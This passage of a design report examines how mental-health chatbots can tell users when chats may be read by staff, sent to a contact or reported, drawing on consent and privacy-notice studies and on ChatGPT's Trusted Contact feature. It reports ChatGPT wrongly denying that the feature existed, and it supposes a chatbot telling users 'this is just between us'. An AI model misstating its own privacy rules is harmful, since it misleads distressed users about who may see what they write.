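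The fall in intention to use the app can be good for users, because those who dislike the rules can go elsewhere. In mental health, it may also harm a user who turns away from the chatbot and has nobody else to talk to. For the company it means lost signups, which a link prevents because nobody reads the text behind it. But participants were only stating their intentions about an app they could not have installed.

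### Hurrying through the installation

An older experiment suggests why people miss a notice even when it is on the screen. Good, Grossklags and colleagues (2007), in *Noticing Notice*, watched 222 people, nearly all students, decide whether to install three programs that came with unwelcome extras of the kind associated with spyware. Anyone who did not cancel early in the installation reached the full licence agreement. One group also saw a short summary before installing, and another saw the same summary just afterwards, with a chance to uninstall.

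When people saw only the licence, 70% installed the weather program. That fell to 30% when they saw the summary beforehand, and 23% installed and kept it when they saw the summary afterwards. The results for the file-sharing program were similar (86%, 31% and 24%), but most people wanted the browser toolbar whatever they read. The summaries repeated facts from the licence, so the people who uninstalled a program after reading one had already clicked past those facts in longer form.

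In the group that saw the summary beforehand, people who installed the weather program had spent an average of 3.4 seconds on that screen, while those who declined had spent 59. When the summary came afterwards, even people who kept the program spent about 14 seconds on it. Good and colleagues think users get caught up in installing and become receptive again once they finish. People with doubts also read for longer, so the reading times alone can't show that reading changed anyone's mind. But regret was common among those who had hurried. At the end, the researchers showed everyone the summaries and asked whether they would install the programs. Only 30% of the people who had installed the weather program despite the earlier summary said yes.

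A chatbot company can't copy the later notice directly, because a user can't take back what she has told a chatbot the way she can uninstall a program. The nearest equivalent is to show the notice after she creates her account and before she can send a first message, so that it doesn't compete with the email and password forms. Nobody has tested whether this timing helps, and she may be just as impatient to start talking by then.

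People still rush through notices, as they did when installing software in 2007. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked parents to decide whether a young child could use a learning app. Parents who received a plain-text privacy policy had to scroll to the end, but their median time on the page was ten seconds.

### What people remember weeks later

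Users have to remember a signup notice until they need it. The evidence on whether they do comes mainly from medical research, where investigators must explain a study before people agree to take part. None of the studies below tested whether people remembered the limits of confidentiality in therapy.

The Swedish alcohol trial is the closest parallel, because the participants were adults looking online for help with a problem many people hide. Ulfsdotter Gunnarsson and colleagues gave about half of them all the study information on one page. The others had to click links to read how the researchers would handle their personal data and report the results. Two months later, 30% of the one-page group and 40% of the link group did not recall reading anything about personal data. Only 9% and 5% recalled reading whom to contact with a complaint about their data. True recall could be lower, because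 about half of the participants did not answer the follow-up questions and the questionnaire included no made-up item to detect false memories.

Some of the comments are more informative than the percentages. One participant wrote, "I'm not sure if I remember correctly, but I know I felt safe." Another remembered that everything would be anonymous and that "nothing would be reported to any government authority?" If a chatbot does escalate, a user who remembers the notice that way would be worse off than one who had forgotten it.

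Longer explanations don't seem to solve the problem. *Patient and Proxy Recall After Providing Written or Oral Informed Consent* (Huttner, von Dach and colleagues, 2022) followed up an antibiotic trial at a Geneva hospital where staff had spent an average of 24 minutes presenting the study. After 30 days, 63% of the patients or relatives remembered consenting, 28% remembered the purpose and 8% the risks. Relatives who had consented on a patient's behalf did no better than the patients, so the patients' age (a median of 83) and recent serious illness don't seem to explain the poor recall. People who had signed a form did no better than those who had consented orally, though only 14 people in the oral group answered.

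Chenaud and colleagues (2006), in *Informed consent for research obtained during the intensive care unit stay*, questioned 44 patients after about ten days. Most (80%) knew that they had been in a trial, but only 32% could also recall its purpose and risk. Of the patients with complete recall, 93% had read the leaflet or asked a question before signing, compared with 60% of the rest. Taking an active part may help people remember, or attentive patients may simply do both.

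People also often misremember who may see their information, which is the main thing a confidentiality notice tells them. In an American study of consent to genomic research, 25% of participants did not recall signing a form and 54% could not correctly report whom they had allowed to receive their data, according to the review *Research participants' perceptions and views on consent for biobank research*. The 54% included people who had not understood that open access let anyone on the internet use the data, as *Open Access Data Sharing in Genomic Research* explains.

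Some of these people may never have taken the information in, rather than forgotten it. The Swedish and Geneva researchers tested memory only at the follow-up, so they can't separate the two. *Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants' experiences* cites a systematic review in which people understood some parts of the consent information better when they were tested sooner, and other studies that found no such link. Designers need to know which problem they have, because a reminder helps users who forgot the notice, but those who never read it need a better screen.

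A signup notice works better for recording a user's choices than for teaching her rules she will need later. If she names a contact in May, the company can still alert that person in November, even if she has forgotten the notice. But a rule about when the chatbot may report what she says can only help her decide what to say if she remembers it.

### A signup that left the feature out

OpenAI could have told users about Trusted Contact at signup, but the app did not mention the feature in the one signup that NPR tested in September 2026. It did ask Megan Lim, a producer who had never used ChatGPT, to pick a voice when she created an account on her phone. When asked directly about Trusted Contact, the chatbot replied that it could see no such general feature and suggested that she was thinking of another app. When told that the feature was ChatGPT's own, it corrected itself and explained that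 users had to switch it on in the settings beforehand.

The reporter, her editor and several other users they asked had never received an alert about the feature either. This is a small test, and companies often change their signup screens. NPR was also looking for only one feature and did not report whether the app disclosed human review. OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said that Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice conversations, which may partly explain the chatbot's first answer. She also said that ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to people who type about suicidal thoughts and significant distress. A week's wait for the contact to accept is most dangerous for those users. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency.

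The test also shows a weakness in relying on people to ask. A user who wonders what happens to her messages will naturally ask the chatbot, which may give her a confident but wrong answer. The company should check the chatbot's answers against its written rules as carefully as it checks the signup screen.

### Building the screen

The example service could show this notice after account creation and before the first message:

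> Some chats don't stay private. If you tell us you plan to end your life, a member of staff will read the chat and may alert the contact you choose below. If you seriously threaten someone, staff may give your messages and account details to the police. A court can order us to hand over any chat.

A field for the contact's details appears underneath, with a button marked "Not now" and a line explaining that staff would have nobody to alert if the user pressed it. The notice is 57 words long, about the length that Ebert and colleagues tested, and takes 12 to 14 seconds to read at the speed they assumed. Within a day, the company can see from its logs how long users stay on the screen. If the median is three seconds, most users have not read the notice. A longer stay is weaker evidence that they have, because people also put their phones down. If the company used a link instead, it would need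 to count how many new users opened it, because the rules would be "available to all users" even if nobody did.

A company can't tell from its consent records whether users understood the notice. In three of the groups that Ma and colleagues studied, parents took a six-question quiz on the policy and could then consent whatever their score. Of those who passed by getting at least five answers right, 96.9% consented, as did 97.3% of those who failed. Asking people whether they understood is little better. Across the whole experiment, 85% said they understood the terms, but most had failed the quiz at the first attempt.

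A comprehension question shows when a user has not understood the notice, and it may also help them understand it. *Interactive Informed Consent* (Rowbotham, Astin and colleagues, 2013) compared a paper consent form with a tablet version that added a video and a short quiz. After a wrong answer, the tablet returned the reader to the relevant passage, and after three attempts it moved on. The next day, patients who had used the tablet answered 75% of questions correctly, against 58% for paper. They also did better on questions that the quiz had not covered (68% against 54%), so they had not merely memorised the answers. However, the video may explain some of the difference, and the tablet version took 23 minutes instead of 13, which is longer than any chatbot company will keep a new user at signup.

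It would be a mistake to keep out users who can't answer the question correctly. In three other groups, Ma and colleagues had parents who scored below the threshold review the material and retake the quiz, and those who failed again could not consent. Two thirds of those who retook the quiz improved, but 84 of the 151 parents in these groups never passed. At that rate, a mental-health service with the same rule would turn away more than half of its new users, including people too tired or distressed to concentrate. Signs of trouble would be users quitting at the question or giving several quick answers in a row, trying each option until one worked.

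The example service could ask one question: "If you wrote that you planned to end your life tonight, what would we do?" The options would be to show only a helpline, to have a staff member read the chat and perhaps alert the user's contact, or to call the police. After a wrong answer, the screen would show the correct one and let the user continue. If many people picked the police, the company would know which sentence in the notice to rewrite.

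Whether to let people skip the notice depends on what they lose by skipping it. *Developing a digital informed consent app* describes a three-minute information video that most participants watched to the end. Others skipped large parts of it, went straight to the consent page and said afterwards that the video was too long. A company can prevent this with a forced wait, but users can wait without reading. Many of them would then leave as soon as the wait ended, which the company could see in its logs. Ma and colleagues made parents spend at least five seconds on each of six highlighted sections. About 31% passed the quiz at the first attempt, compared with 17% of those given plain text, but the difference could be due to chance.

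For a 57-word notice, a screen that the user must dismiss is probably enough, without a timer. The screen should include a helpline number that works before signup is complete, for people who download the app in the middle of the night. Users should be able to skip the contact field. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others, and some will not name anyone. The company should know how many accounts have no contact before it advertises the alert as a safeguard.

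## Reminding users when a sensitive disclosure begins

A user who dismissed the signup notice may need it months later, when she first writes that she wants to die. A contextual reminder would show her the rule on reporting and escalation during that conversation. *Designing Reflective Thinking-Based Contextual Privacy Policy for Mobile Applications* (2026) argues for such notices in ordinary apps because people who see a policy only when they first open an app find it hard to connect with situations that come up later. Chatbot software has to detect from the user's words that a sensitive disclosure has begun, and by the time it can do so reliably, she may already have written something the company escalates.

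### One notice shown at four moments

In 2015, Rebecca Balebako and four colleagues published the most direct experiment on timing. They built a quiz app with 11 questions about African-American scientists and inventors, and gave it a privacy notice stating that the app shared the user's browser history with advertising networks. The app didn't share it, and the researchers told participants so at the end. Four groups saw the same notice at different times: in the app store, when the app opened, during the quiz or after it. A fifth group saw no notice. Balebako described the study at a 2016 workshop of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, and the FTC's *Putting Disclosures to the Test Workshop Transcript Segment 2* includes her account.

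The researchers ran the experiment as a web survey with 277 people and a field experiment with 126, according to the slides in the FTC's *Putting Disclosures to the Test* (2016). The web participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid tasks. They played the quiz on an imitation phone in their browser, answered questions about their privacy preferences, and then took a memory test. The field participants installed the app on real Android phones and received the memory questions by email 24 hours after finishing the quiz.

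In both versions, people who saw the notice in the app store did not do significantly better on the memory test than people who saw no notice. Those who saw it when the app opened, during the quiz or afterwards did better, but the researchers could not detect any difference between these three moments. In a further web survey, they tried other designs for the app-store notice. These improved recall, but not to the level of a notice shown during use.

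Even the best groups remembered the notice poorly. Only 40-odd percent of the best web group answered correctly, and the average across all the web groups was 25%. The questions were multiple choice, which is easier than recalling a notice unaided.

The tie between the three later moments is weak evidence that they work equally well. If the five groups were the same size, each had about 55 people in the web survey and 25 in the field. With groups that small, a difference between two moments would be statistically significant only if it reached roughly 18 percentage points in the survey or 25 points in the field. A designer can conclude that the app store is a poor place for the only notice, but not that a notice shown when the app opens works as well as one shown during use.

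The notice during the quiz was also not quite a contextual reminder, because it interrupted a quiz about inventors with information about browser history. A reminder about suicide that appears while a user is writing about suicide might work better because it is relevant, or worse because she is upset. Remembering the message a day later also matters less for a reminder than for a signup notice, because the user has to act on a reminder within seconds. She needs to understand it at the time, and Balebako and her colleagues didn't test that.

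### Giving a reason

Android and iPhone apps need the user's permission to read the contact list or use the microphone. In *Explanation Beats Context*, Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021) tested whether the timing of such requests matters, and whether it matters if the developer explains the reason for them. They recruited 473 MTurk workers in the United States and built clickable imitations of 30 real apps. Each participant used four of them. One app asked for permission as soon as it opened, and another asked when the participant reached the feature that needed it. The other two used the same two timings but first showed a one-sentence explanation, such as that the app needed the user's location to find nearby bus stops.

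Participants then said whether they would grant the permission, and rated how informed their decision was and how clear they found the app's purpose in asking. The table gives the effects from the researchers' statistical model, in points on a seven-point scale. (The last row combines the separate effects of timing and explanation with the interaction between them.)

| Permission request | How informed the decision felt | How clear the purpose was |
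|---|---|---|
| On opening, no explanation | Baseline | Baseline |
| In context, no explanation | +0.30 | +0.36 |
| On opening, with explanation | +0.66 | +0.93 |
| In context, with explanation | +0.59 | +0.92 |

When the app gave no explanation, asking in context helped, presumably because people could see what the app was trying to do. When it gave one, timing made almost no difference to either rating, though it still affected what people agreed to. They granted 74% of requests made without a reason when the app opened, and 92% of those made in context with a reason.

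These ratings show how informed people felt, which can be very different from what they knew. When Elbitar and colleagues asked participants to write down what the explanation had said, only 49% of the 899 answers were at least partly right, although each explanation was a single sentence that the participant had just seen. 45% of the answers were unrelated to the explanation. At the FTC workshop, the advertising researcher Mariea Grubbs Hoy described a similar gap in her study of a prescription drug website. 80% of participants said they had read at least half of the risk information, but eye-tracking showed that most had not.

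The explanations behind the 92% described what people would gain from granting access, and people granted more of it. A chatbot company could misuse the same technique to keep users talking. If a reminder reads "We may review this chat so that we can support you better", a user may feel well informed and carry on without learning that an employee could alert her sister. If the company judged the reminder by how many users continued, it would look successful.

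Both experiments are consistent with the finding by Ebert and colleagues that a dedicated screen beat text embedded in feature screens. Ebert's team changed how prominent the notice was, Balebako's changed when it appeared, and Elbitar's changed both when it appeared and whether people got a reason. Since people skimmed past Ebert's embedded text, even a well-timed reminder can fail if it is a grey line under the message box. A sensible reminder would therefore have its own card, appear once the user is in the conversation, and include a short, honest reason. This design combines results from three studies, and nobody has tested the combination.

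No one appears to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 that put a notice inside a chatbot conversation and then measured whether users remembered or understood it. Some studies measure how much people disclose, but that doesn't show whether they understood the notice. The evidence on timing and reasons comes from quizzes and mock apps, whose users had nothing sensitive to disclose.

### What ChatGPT tells a user before an alert

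The nearest thing to a contextual reminder about escalation in a widely used product is one step of Trusted Contact, ChatGPT's optional alert feature. As OpenAI described it in May 2026, the process works like this:

1. An adult opens the settings and nominates one other adult.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If they decline, the user can nominate somebody else.
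3. OpenAI's software detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It encourages her to get in touch with that person herself, and suggests ways to start the conversation.
5. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the situation. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers find that there may be a serious concern, the contact receives a short email, text message or in-app notification. It gives the general reason, asks them to check in, and links to guidance on difficult conversations. It contains no chat details.

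The message in the fourth step has the form of a contextual reminder, because it appears inside the conversation and concerns what the user has just written. But it comes after the disclosure that triggered it, so it can only help her decide what to do next, not whether to tell ChatGPT.

If the review takes 40 minutes, she still has that long to ring her sister, who will then hear the news from her before getting a text message from a company. The suggested opening lines help because many people would not know how to begin.

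As OpenAI describes it, the message mentions the contact but not the human reviewers, who check every alert first and let the contact hear only about cases they take seriously. A user who reads that OpenAI "may notify" her sister could reasonably assume that software makes the decision. She may also imagine her sister reading the whole conversation, unless the message explains how little the alert contains. The actual message may include more than the description does, but anyone copying the idea should mention both the human review and the alert's limited contents.

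OpenAI also says that users can remove or change their contact at any time, but it doesn't say in its announcement whether removing the contact during the review would stop the alert. If it would, a person determined to die could stop the alert when it matters most. If it wouldn't, users may feel misled about being able to remove the contact at any time. OpenAI has to decide whether removal stops the alert and tell users in the notice.

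None of the six steps includes telling the user what the reviewers decided. Someone who gets the message late at night could lie awake wondering whether her sister knows. A follow-up message, such as "We have not contacted anyone" or "We have asked Maria to check on you", would resolve this, though the latter might alarm someone who had hoped to be left alone.

### Choosing the trigger

Suppose a user of the example service writes 20 messages one evening. In the third, she mentions that she has barely slept since her divorce. In the twelfth, she writes that her children would be better off without her. In the fifteenth, she describes how she plans to end her life that night, so under rule (b) an employee will read the chat and may alert her contact. The company could show the reminder at any of these three points.

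| Trigger | Point in the conversation | What she can still decide | Who else would see the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| First emotional topic | Message 3 | Whether to discuss any of it here | Nearly everyone who uses a mental-health chatbot |
| First sign of risk | Message 12 | Whether to describe the plan | Many people in low spirits, and some who are grieving or writing fiction |
| Just before escalation | Message 15 | Only what to do next | Few people, if the detection is good |

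A reminder at message 3 gives her the most freedom, but it also shows a paragraph about suicide and the staff to people who came to talk about insomnia, most of whom will never write anything that a rule covers. A reminder at message 15 reaches the right users but comes too late, as OpenAI's message does. Message 12 is the best of the three for the example service, because she has begun to talk about danger but has not yet written what would lead an employee to read the chat.

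The example service could also give this reminder without adding an interruption, by putting it on the helpline card that its software shows under rule (a) when someone talks about suicide. The company would have to make sure the software treats a remark like the one about her children as talk of suicide, even though she never uses the word.

Some users may make a sensitive disclosure in their first message. A reminder triggered by that message would come too late, so the signup notice is the only chance to warn them beforehand. In principle, software on the phone could check a draft and show the reminder before the user presses "send". But many people would object to software reading words they had decided not to send, and if the check ran on the company's servers, the draft would already have left the phone.

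### Why "sensitive information" is a poor trigger

It may seem safer to avoid judging danger and show the reminder whenever a conversation reveals something sensitive. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, give a good idea of how often that would happen. (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.)

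One study used 240 profiles from a national US health survey, 80 each from people with low, moderate and serious psychological distress. One language model played each person in a text chat, with instructions to keep personal details private by default, while another played a supportive chatbot that could not see the profile. Afterwards, a model was used to infer 21 facts about the person from each conversation, with up to three guesses for each fact. In 239 of the 240 conversations, it correctly guessed at least one of six sensitive mental-health facts, such as whether the person had a diagnosed condition or was receiving counselling.

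The figure of 239 is high partly because of the scoring. One of the six facts was the person's level of distress, which has only three possible values, so three guesses were bound to include the correct one. Even when only the first guess counted, the model correctly inferred the person's mental-health conditions in about 222 of the 240 conversations.

Real users would probably reveal somewhat less about their mental health, so Wang and colleagues think they overestimated the exposure of this information. They compared the artificial conversations with transcripts of real counselling sessions. Both revealed about nine of the 21 facts on average, but the artificial ones contained much more about mental health and less about things like age and education. How depressed the person was, for instance, came up in 86% of the artificial conversations and 27% of the real ones.

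A reminder that appeared whenever software could infer something sensitive would appear in most conversations on a mental-health service, so it would act as a second signup notice that also interrupts the user. Waiting until a conversation was long wouldn't help much, since length explained only about 4% of the variation in how many facts the model could infer. The level of distress made no detectable difference, with the model recovering on average 40% of the profile when distress was low and 41% when it was moderate or serious.

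Wang and colleagues studied inference and didn't check whether any of the conversations would have led a company to alert a contact or call the police. A person can reveal an anxiety disorder, two medications and a divorce without saying anything close to what an escalation rule covers. Signs of danger can therefore still be a good trigger for a reminder about escalation, even though exposure was no greater among the most distressed, because escalation rules concern danger.

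The study does bear on the reminder's wording, though. If software can infer a condition that a user never names, it can also flag someone who never writes "suicide". A reminder that begins "If you tell us you plan to end your life" would lead that person to think they won't be flagged as long as they avoid the words. "If it looks as though you plan to end your life" describes the detection more accurately.

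Wang and colleagues recommend something close to a contextual reminder, with light cues shown selectively during the conversation so that they don't disrupt the support. They haven't tested these cues, and they leave the question of whether users would behave differently to future research. They also suggest a summary at the end of a conversation listing what the company could infer from it. This might help a user decide whether to delete the chat, but it would come too late to warn them about escalation.

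### How often the software will be wrong

Any trigger based on danger depends on software that makes mistakes, and because serious danger is rare, most of the reminders may go to people who are not in it. Suppose that a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,500 are at serious risk. Its detector catches 90% of those at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. (All these figures are invented. OpenAI gave no error rates when it announced Trusted Contact.)

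The detector correctly flags 90% of 1,500 people, or 1,350, and misses the other 150. It also flags 1% of the remaining 998,500 people, or 9,985. In total, 11,335 users see a reminder, and the share who are at serious risk is

1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 9,985) = 11.9%.

So about 12% of the reminders are correct, even though the detector sounds excellent. The other rows in the table show what happens if the company changes it.

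| At-risk users caught | Other users wrongly flagged | Correct reminders | Mistaken reminders | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 99% | 1% | 1,485 | 9,985 | 13% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | 57% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 900 | about 1,000 | 47% |

Cutting false alarms to a tenth changes the share a great deal, but catching nearly everyone at risk barely changes it, because so few people are at risk. In practice, a company that makes its detector stricter to reduce false alarms will usually also miss more people in danger, as in the last row, where the detector misses 600.

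The calculation assumes that the software judges each user once. If it judged every conversation separately, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time and independent errors, about 40% of users who were never at risk would see at least one mistaken reminder over 50 conversations. The true share would be lower, because the same few people who write dark poetry would set off the detector repeatedly. But a designer who hears that a detector is "99% accurate" should ask whether that means per message, per conversation or per user.

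A company can accept many more of these errors in reminders than in alerts. In the first row, it shows about seven mistaken reminders for every correct one. Each mistaken reminder takes a few seconds of someone's time and perhaps startles them, but it discloses nothing to anyone else. If the correct reminder lets a woman in danger choose what to say and whom to call, seven small annoyances may be acceptable. Seven mistaken alerts would not be, because each would tell someone like a mother or a friend that the user might be suicidal, and the company could not take that back. The user might then stop confiding in the chatbot, and the contact might ignore the next alert even if it was correct.

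Human review helps make the alerts more accurate. If reviewers dismissed 95% of the mistaken flags and passed on 90% of the correct ones, the company would send about 1,215 correct alerts and 499 mistaken ones, so 71% would be correct. But employees would have read the chats of nearly 10,000 people who were not at serious risk, and having an employee read a chat is itself an escalation.

The company should therefore set a loose threshold for the reminder and a strict one for sending a chat to staff. A loose detector might catch 97% of the people at risk and wrongly flag 3% of the rest. About 31,000 users would then see a reminder, and fewer than 5% of them would be at serious risk, but nobody would read their chats as a result. The loose threshold also partly fixes the timing problem, since the software can act on a remark about the children before it detects a plan. The main limit on how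 loose the threshold can be is that people stop noticing a message they see often.

Users who have seen a reminder in one chat may also assume that a later chat without one is private, even though a court order under rule (d) could still cover it and the detector will miss some people. The signup notice has to explain what happens when the software detects nothing, and the reminder should not imply that chats without one are private.

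### Writing the reminder

For the example service, the helpline card could carry this text:

> If it looks as though you plan to end your life, a member of staff will read this chat. They may ask your chosen contact to check on you, but they won't send that person the chat or call the police. Nobody on our staff is reading this chat now.

The first sentence is conditional, so it stays true for the thousands of people who see the reminder by mistake. A bereaved man who reads "We are worried about you" may feel that the company has misjudged him, while the conditional version only states a rule. The phrase "check on you" gives the reason without promising a rescue. The last sentence answers the question many users would have next, but the company can use it only if the reminder is triggered more easily than the review. If the user has not named a contact, the second sentence should change to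 "You haven't chosen a contact, so we would have nobody to alert."

Under the text, the card could have a button to call the helpline and another to change the contact. It should not stop her from typing. Someone close to acting may be deciding whether to seek help at all, and having to press "I understand" before she can go on puts a barrier in her way. The drawback is that she can ignore a card that doesn't interrupt her, and nobody has measured which problem matters more here.

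The reminder also has to show clearly that it comes from the company. In the permission study by Elbitar and colleagues, 37% of participants thought that an explanation from the app's developer came from the phone's operating system. In a chat the confusion could be worse, because the reminder appears among sympathetic messages from the chatbot. If it looks like one of them, the user may take it as part of the conversation and reply to it.

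Research on advertising suggests that a clearer label helps only partly. David Hyman, a law professor who spoke at the same workshop, had shown people "native" advertisements, which imitate the articles around them. According to the FTC transcript, 37% recognised them as advertising, compared with 81% for ordinary advertisements. When he added a large bar reading "paid ad" to one of them, recognition rose from 40% to 56%. A reminder should have the company's name at the top and a different background from the chat, but some users will still misread it.

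As with the signup screen, the company should check how the chatbot answers questions about the card, since a soothing "this is just between us" would undo the card's warning.

In a voice conversation, other speech can distract the user from the reminder. The FTC's *Putting Disclosures to the Test* (2016), a staff summary of the workshop, describes a study of 202 parents who played a children's game that was really an advertisement for a breakfast snack. Parents who got a written disclosure with a voice-over were worse at recognising the advertising than those who got only the text. Nathaniel Evans, who ran the study, thought the voice had competed with the sound of the game. A voice chatbot should therefore finish its sentence, speak the reminder on its own and then wait. It should also allow for the possibility that the user is not alone, because a reminder about suicide played through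 a phone's loudspeaker could reveal to her family what she has been talking about.

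## Writing a short summary with detail behind it

The signup screen and the reminder card each have room for about 60 words, which isn't enough for all of a company's escalation rules. A layered notice can keep the rest behind a link or button. A user can find out in seconds whether staff might read her chat, and tap for more if she wants to know exactly what her sister would receive. But most people don't tap, so the designer has to choose what goes in the first layer as if users will see nothing else.

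### What regulators recommend

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to tell people a lot about how they use personal data, and to do so concisely. *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (2017), from the Article 29 Working Party of EU national data-protection authorities, recommends layered notices as a way to do both. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party, has endorsed the guidelines. They say the first layer should cover who the company is, why it uses the data, what rights people have, and whatever affects people most or could surprise them. The layers must not contradict each other, and a stack of pages that takes several clicks to read doesn't count as a layered notice. For apps, the guidelines suggest keeping privacy information no more than "two taps away".

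The UK regulator, the ICO, gives similar advice in *What methods can we use to provide privacy information?* It recommends a prominent, early warning in the top layer about any use of data that people are likely to find unexpected or objectionable, or that would affect them significantly. Companies have some discretion over the rest.

As an example of detail for a deeper layer, the same page gives the circumstances in which a company may disclose data to the police. That makes sense for an online shop, whose customers would be unlikely to change their orders if they knew. But a user of a mental-health chatbot may not expect staff to report her, and a report could affect her badly. By the ICO's test, the fact that staff may call the police belongs at the top, and only the finer details can go in a deeper layer.

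This year, 25 national authorities in Europe are also checking compliance with these duties in a joint enforcement action that began on 19 March, according to ICS's *EDPB launches its CEF action for 2026 on transparency and information obligations* (2026).

### When readers stop at the first layer

In the most direct test of layering, *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats* (2009), McDonald, Reeder and colleagues gave 749 internet users one privacy policy each and asked them four multiple-choice questions about it. The policies came from six companies, including Disney, Microsoft and IBM, but the researchers changed every name to "Acme". Some participants got the ordinary policy, which ranged from 928 to 6,329 words. Others got a layered version, in which a one-screen summary linked to the full policy, or a standardised report. Software generated the report's standard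 phrases from a machine-readable policy, but companies could add their own text, so companies with identical practices could have different reports. Participants could search the policy while they answered, so the experiment tested whether they could find and interpret the information rather than remember it.

Only three of the companies had policies in all three formats. The table averages the scores for those three companies, so that each column covers the same ones.

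| Question | Ordinary policy | Layered policy | Standardised report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the site use cookies? | 95% correct | 78% | 94% |
| Might the company share your email address with marketers? | 55% | 57% | 65% |
| Might it use your phone number for telemarketing? | 35% | 28% | 67% |

The cookie question was the easiest, and it shows the drawback of layering most clearly. One company's summary included instructions for turning cookies off in the browser but no statement that the site used them. Of the people who saw this summary, 69% answered correctly, compared with 86% of those given the company's ordinary policy. The answer was one click away, but McDonald and colleagues concluded that few people went past the first page.

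On the telemarketing question, people with a layered policy were right less often than the one time in three expected from guessing. The gap between layered and ordinary policies on this question could be due to chance when both are compared for the same three companies. The gap also depends on the scoring, because some policies were so vague that "the policy does not say" was a defensible answer. Such vagueness is still a problem for a chatbot company, because a user who thinks the notice doesn't mention the police has missed the rule, whatever a lawyer would say about the wording.

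The fourth question was whether the policy linked to a web form for leaving the company's marketing list. It isn't in the table because the correct answer varied between versions of the same policy. When one company put the opt-out text in its first layer, 92% of people answered correctly. Another company's first layer had a link labelled only "Web form", which people had to click to find out what it did, and 18% answered correctly. Both policies were layered, so readers' understanding depends on what the designer puts in the first layer and how clearly the links describe what they lead to.

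People answered faster with the layered versions (5.7 minutes on the telemarketing question, against 8.2 with ordinary policies). They also rated the layered versions slightly easier to understand (4.8 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale), although they had understood less. A company that asked its users which notice they preferred could easily choose the one they understood less well.

The standardised report did best on the hardest question, but for the experiment the researchers had displayed some details that are normally behind links. Earlier testing had shown that people rarely opened those links.

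These participants had a specific question to answer and hoped to win a gift certificate. Someone signing up to talk about her divorce has neither reason to click, and in the fitness-app experiment by Ebert and colleagues only 2.5% opened the notice link. But escalation rules are shorter than ordinary privacy policies, which makes them easier to summarize. McDonald and colleagues warned that a layered notice hides information unless the designer can fit every topic users care about on one page. That is quite possible for four rules, but nearly impossible for a retailer's policy of several thousand words.

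### How much a summary can leave out

A designer might shorten a notice by leaving out what users already expect. Gluck, Schaub and colleagues tested this in *How Short Is Too Short?* (2016), using privacy notices for a Fitbit fitness wearable. They condensed Fitbit's 3,500-word privacy policy and its friendlier 1,300-word version into a notice that would fit on a phone.

They then measured what people expected. Seventy MTurk workers spent two minutes looking at the product's website, then rated how likely the device was to do various things, some real, such as recording distance walked, and some invented, such as collecting the wearer's shoe size. The researchers used the answers to make two shorter notices. The medium one left out every practice that more than 85% of people had expected, and the short one left out every practice that more than 70% had expected. In a second survey, 400 people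 looked at the same website, and all but a control group then saw one of the notices. Everyone then rated the same kind of list.

Schaub presented the results at the workshop where Balebako described her study of timing, and the transcript is in the FTC's *Putting Disclosures to the Test Workshop* (2016). People who saw a notice knew more about the device's practices than people who saw none. The medium notice worked about as well as the full one, but awareness fell significantly with the short notice, even though each of its sections told readers that the website listed further practices. Schaub inferred that the best cut-off must lie somewhere between those used for the medium and short notices.

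The paper's own conclusion is less encouraging, because leaving out expected practices sometimes made people less aware of them and didn't make them more aware of the practices that remained. Readers may have assumed the list was complete, so when a practice they had half expected was missing, they decided the device didn't do it. The same could happen with a chatbot notice that mentions alerts to a contact but not to the police.

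People spent between 20 and 60 seconds on the notice regardless of its length, so they read a smaller share of a longer one. Ebert and colleagues cite an extreme case, an experiment with a made-up social network where people spent an average of 74 seconds on a 7,977-word policy that would have taken about half an hour to read.

The evidence that simpler wording helps is weaker than the popularity of the advice suggests. According to a summary published by the consumer group Public Citizen, Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton of the University of Chicago tested privacy notices rewritten according to recommended practice and "warning labels" that listed only the least expected practices. Neither made much difference to what people understood or how much personal information they shared. This is consistent with the fitness study, in which the clear gain came from seeing a notice at all. But designers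 can't assume that a notice will work just because it is short and contains the surprising parts.

Newer evidence suggests that repetition helps. In the 2026 experiment on a children's learning app, Ma and colleagues showed one group of parents the full policy, then a recap in seven illustrated slides, each with a question and a short answer. In this group, 42% passed the quiz on the first attempt, compared with 17% of parents who saw only the text, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The slide group had also seen the main terms twice and spent a median of 70 seconds on them, compared with 10 seconds for the text. Another group saw plain-language explanations next to highlighted passages of the policy, and 21% passed, compared with 19% of those who saw the highlighting alone. A good explanation may therefore do little when it is surrounded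 by long text.

### What belongs in the first layer

Together, these results suggest that anything that would surprise users and could change what they say belongs in the first layer. Most users will never learn about it otherwise. Details that couldn't change what they say can go in a later layer.

In the example service, an employee reads the chat when a user describes a plan to end her life. This belongs in the first layer because many users wouldn't expect it, and some wouldn't describe the plan if they knew. The helpline card that appears when someone mentions suicide may also surprise people, but few would say less because of it, so it can go further down. The first layer should also include the possible police report about threats and the court orders. It should also state that staff don't call the police about suicide, because a user who wrongly expects them to may say nothing at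 all, and the true rule would surprise her as much as it would surprise someone who expected secrecy.

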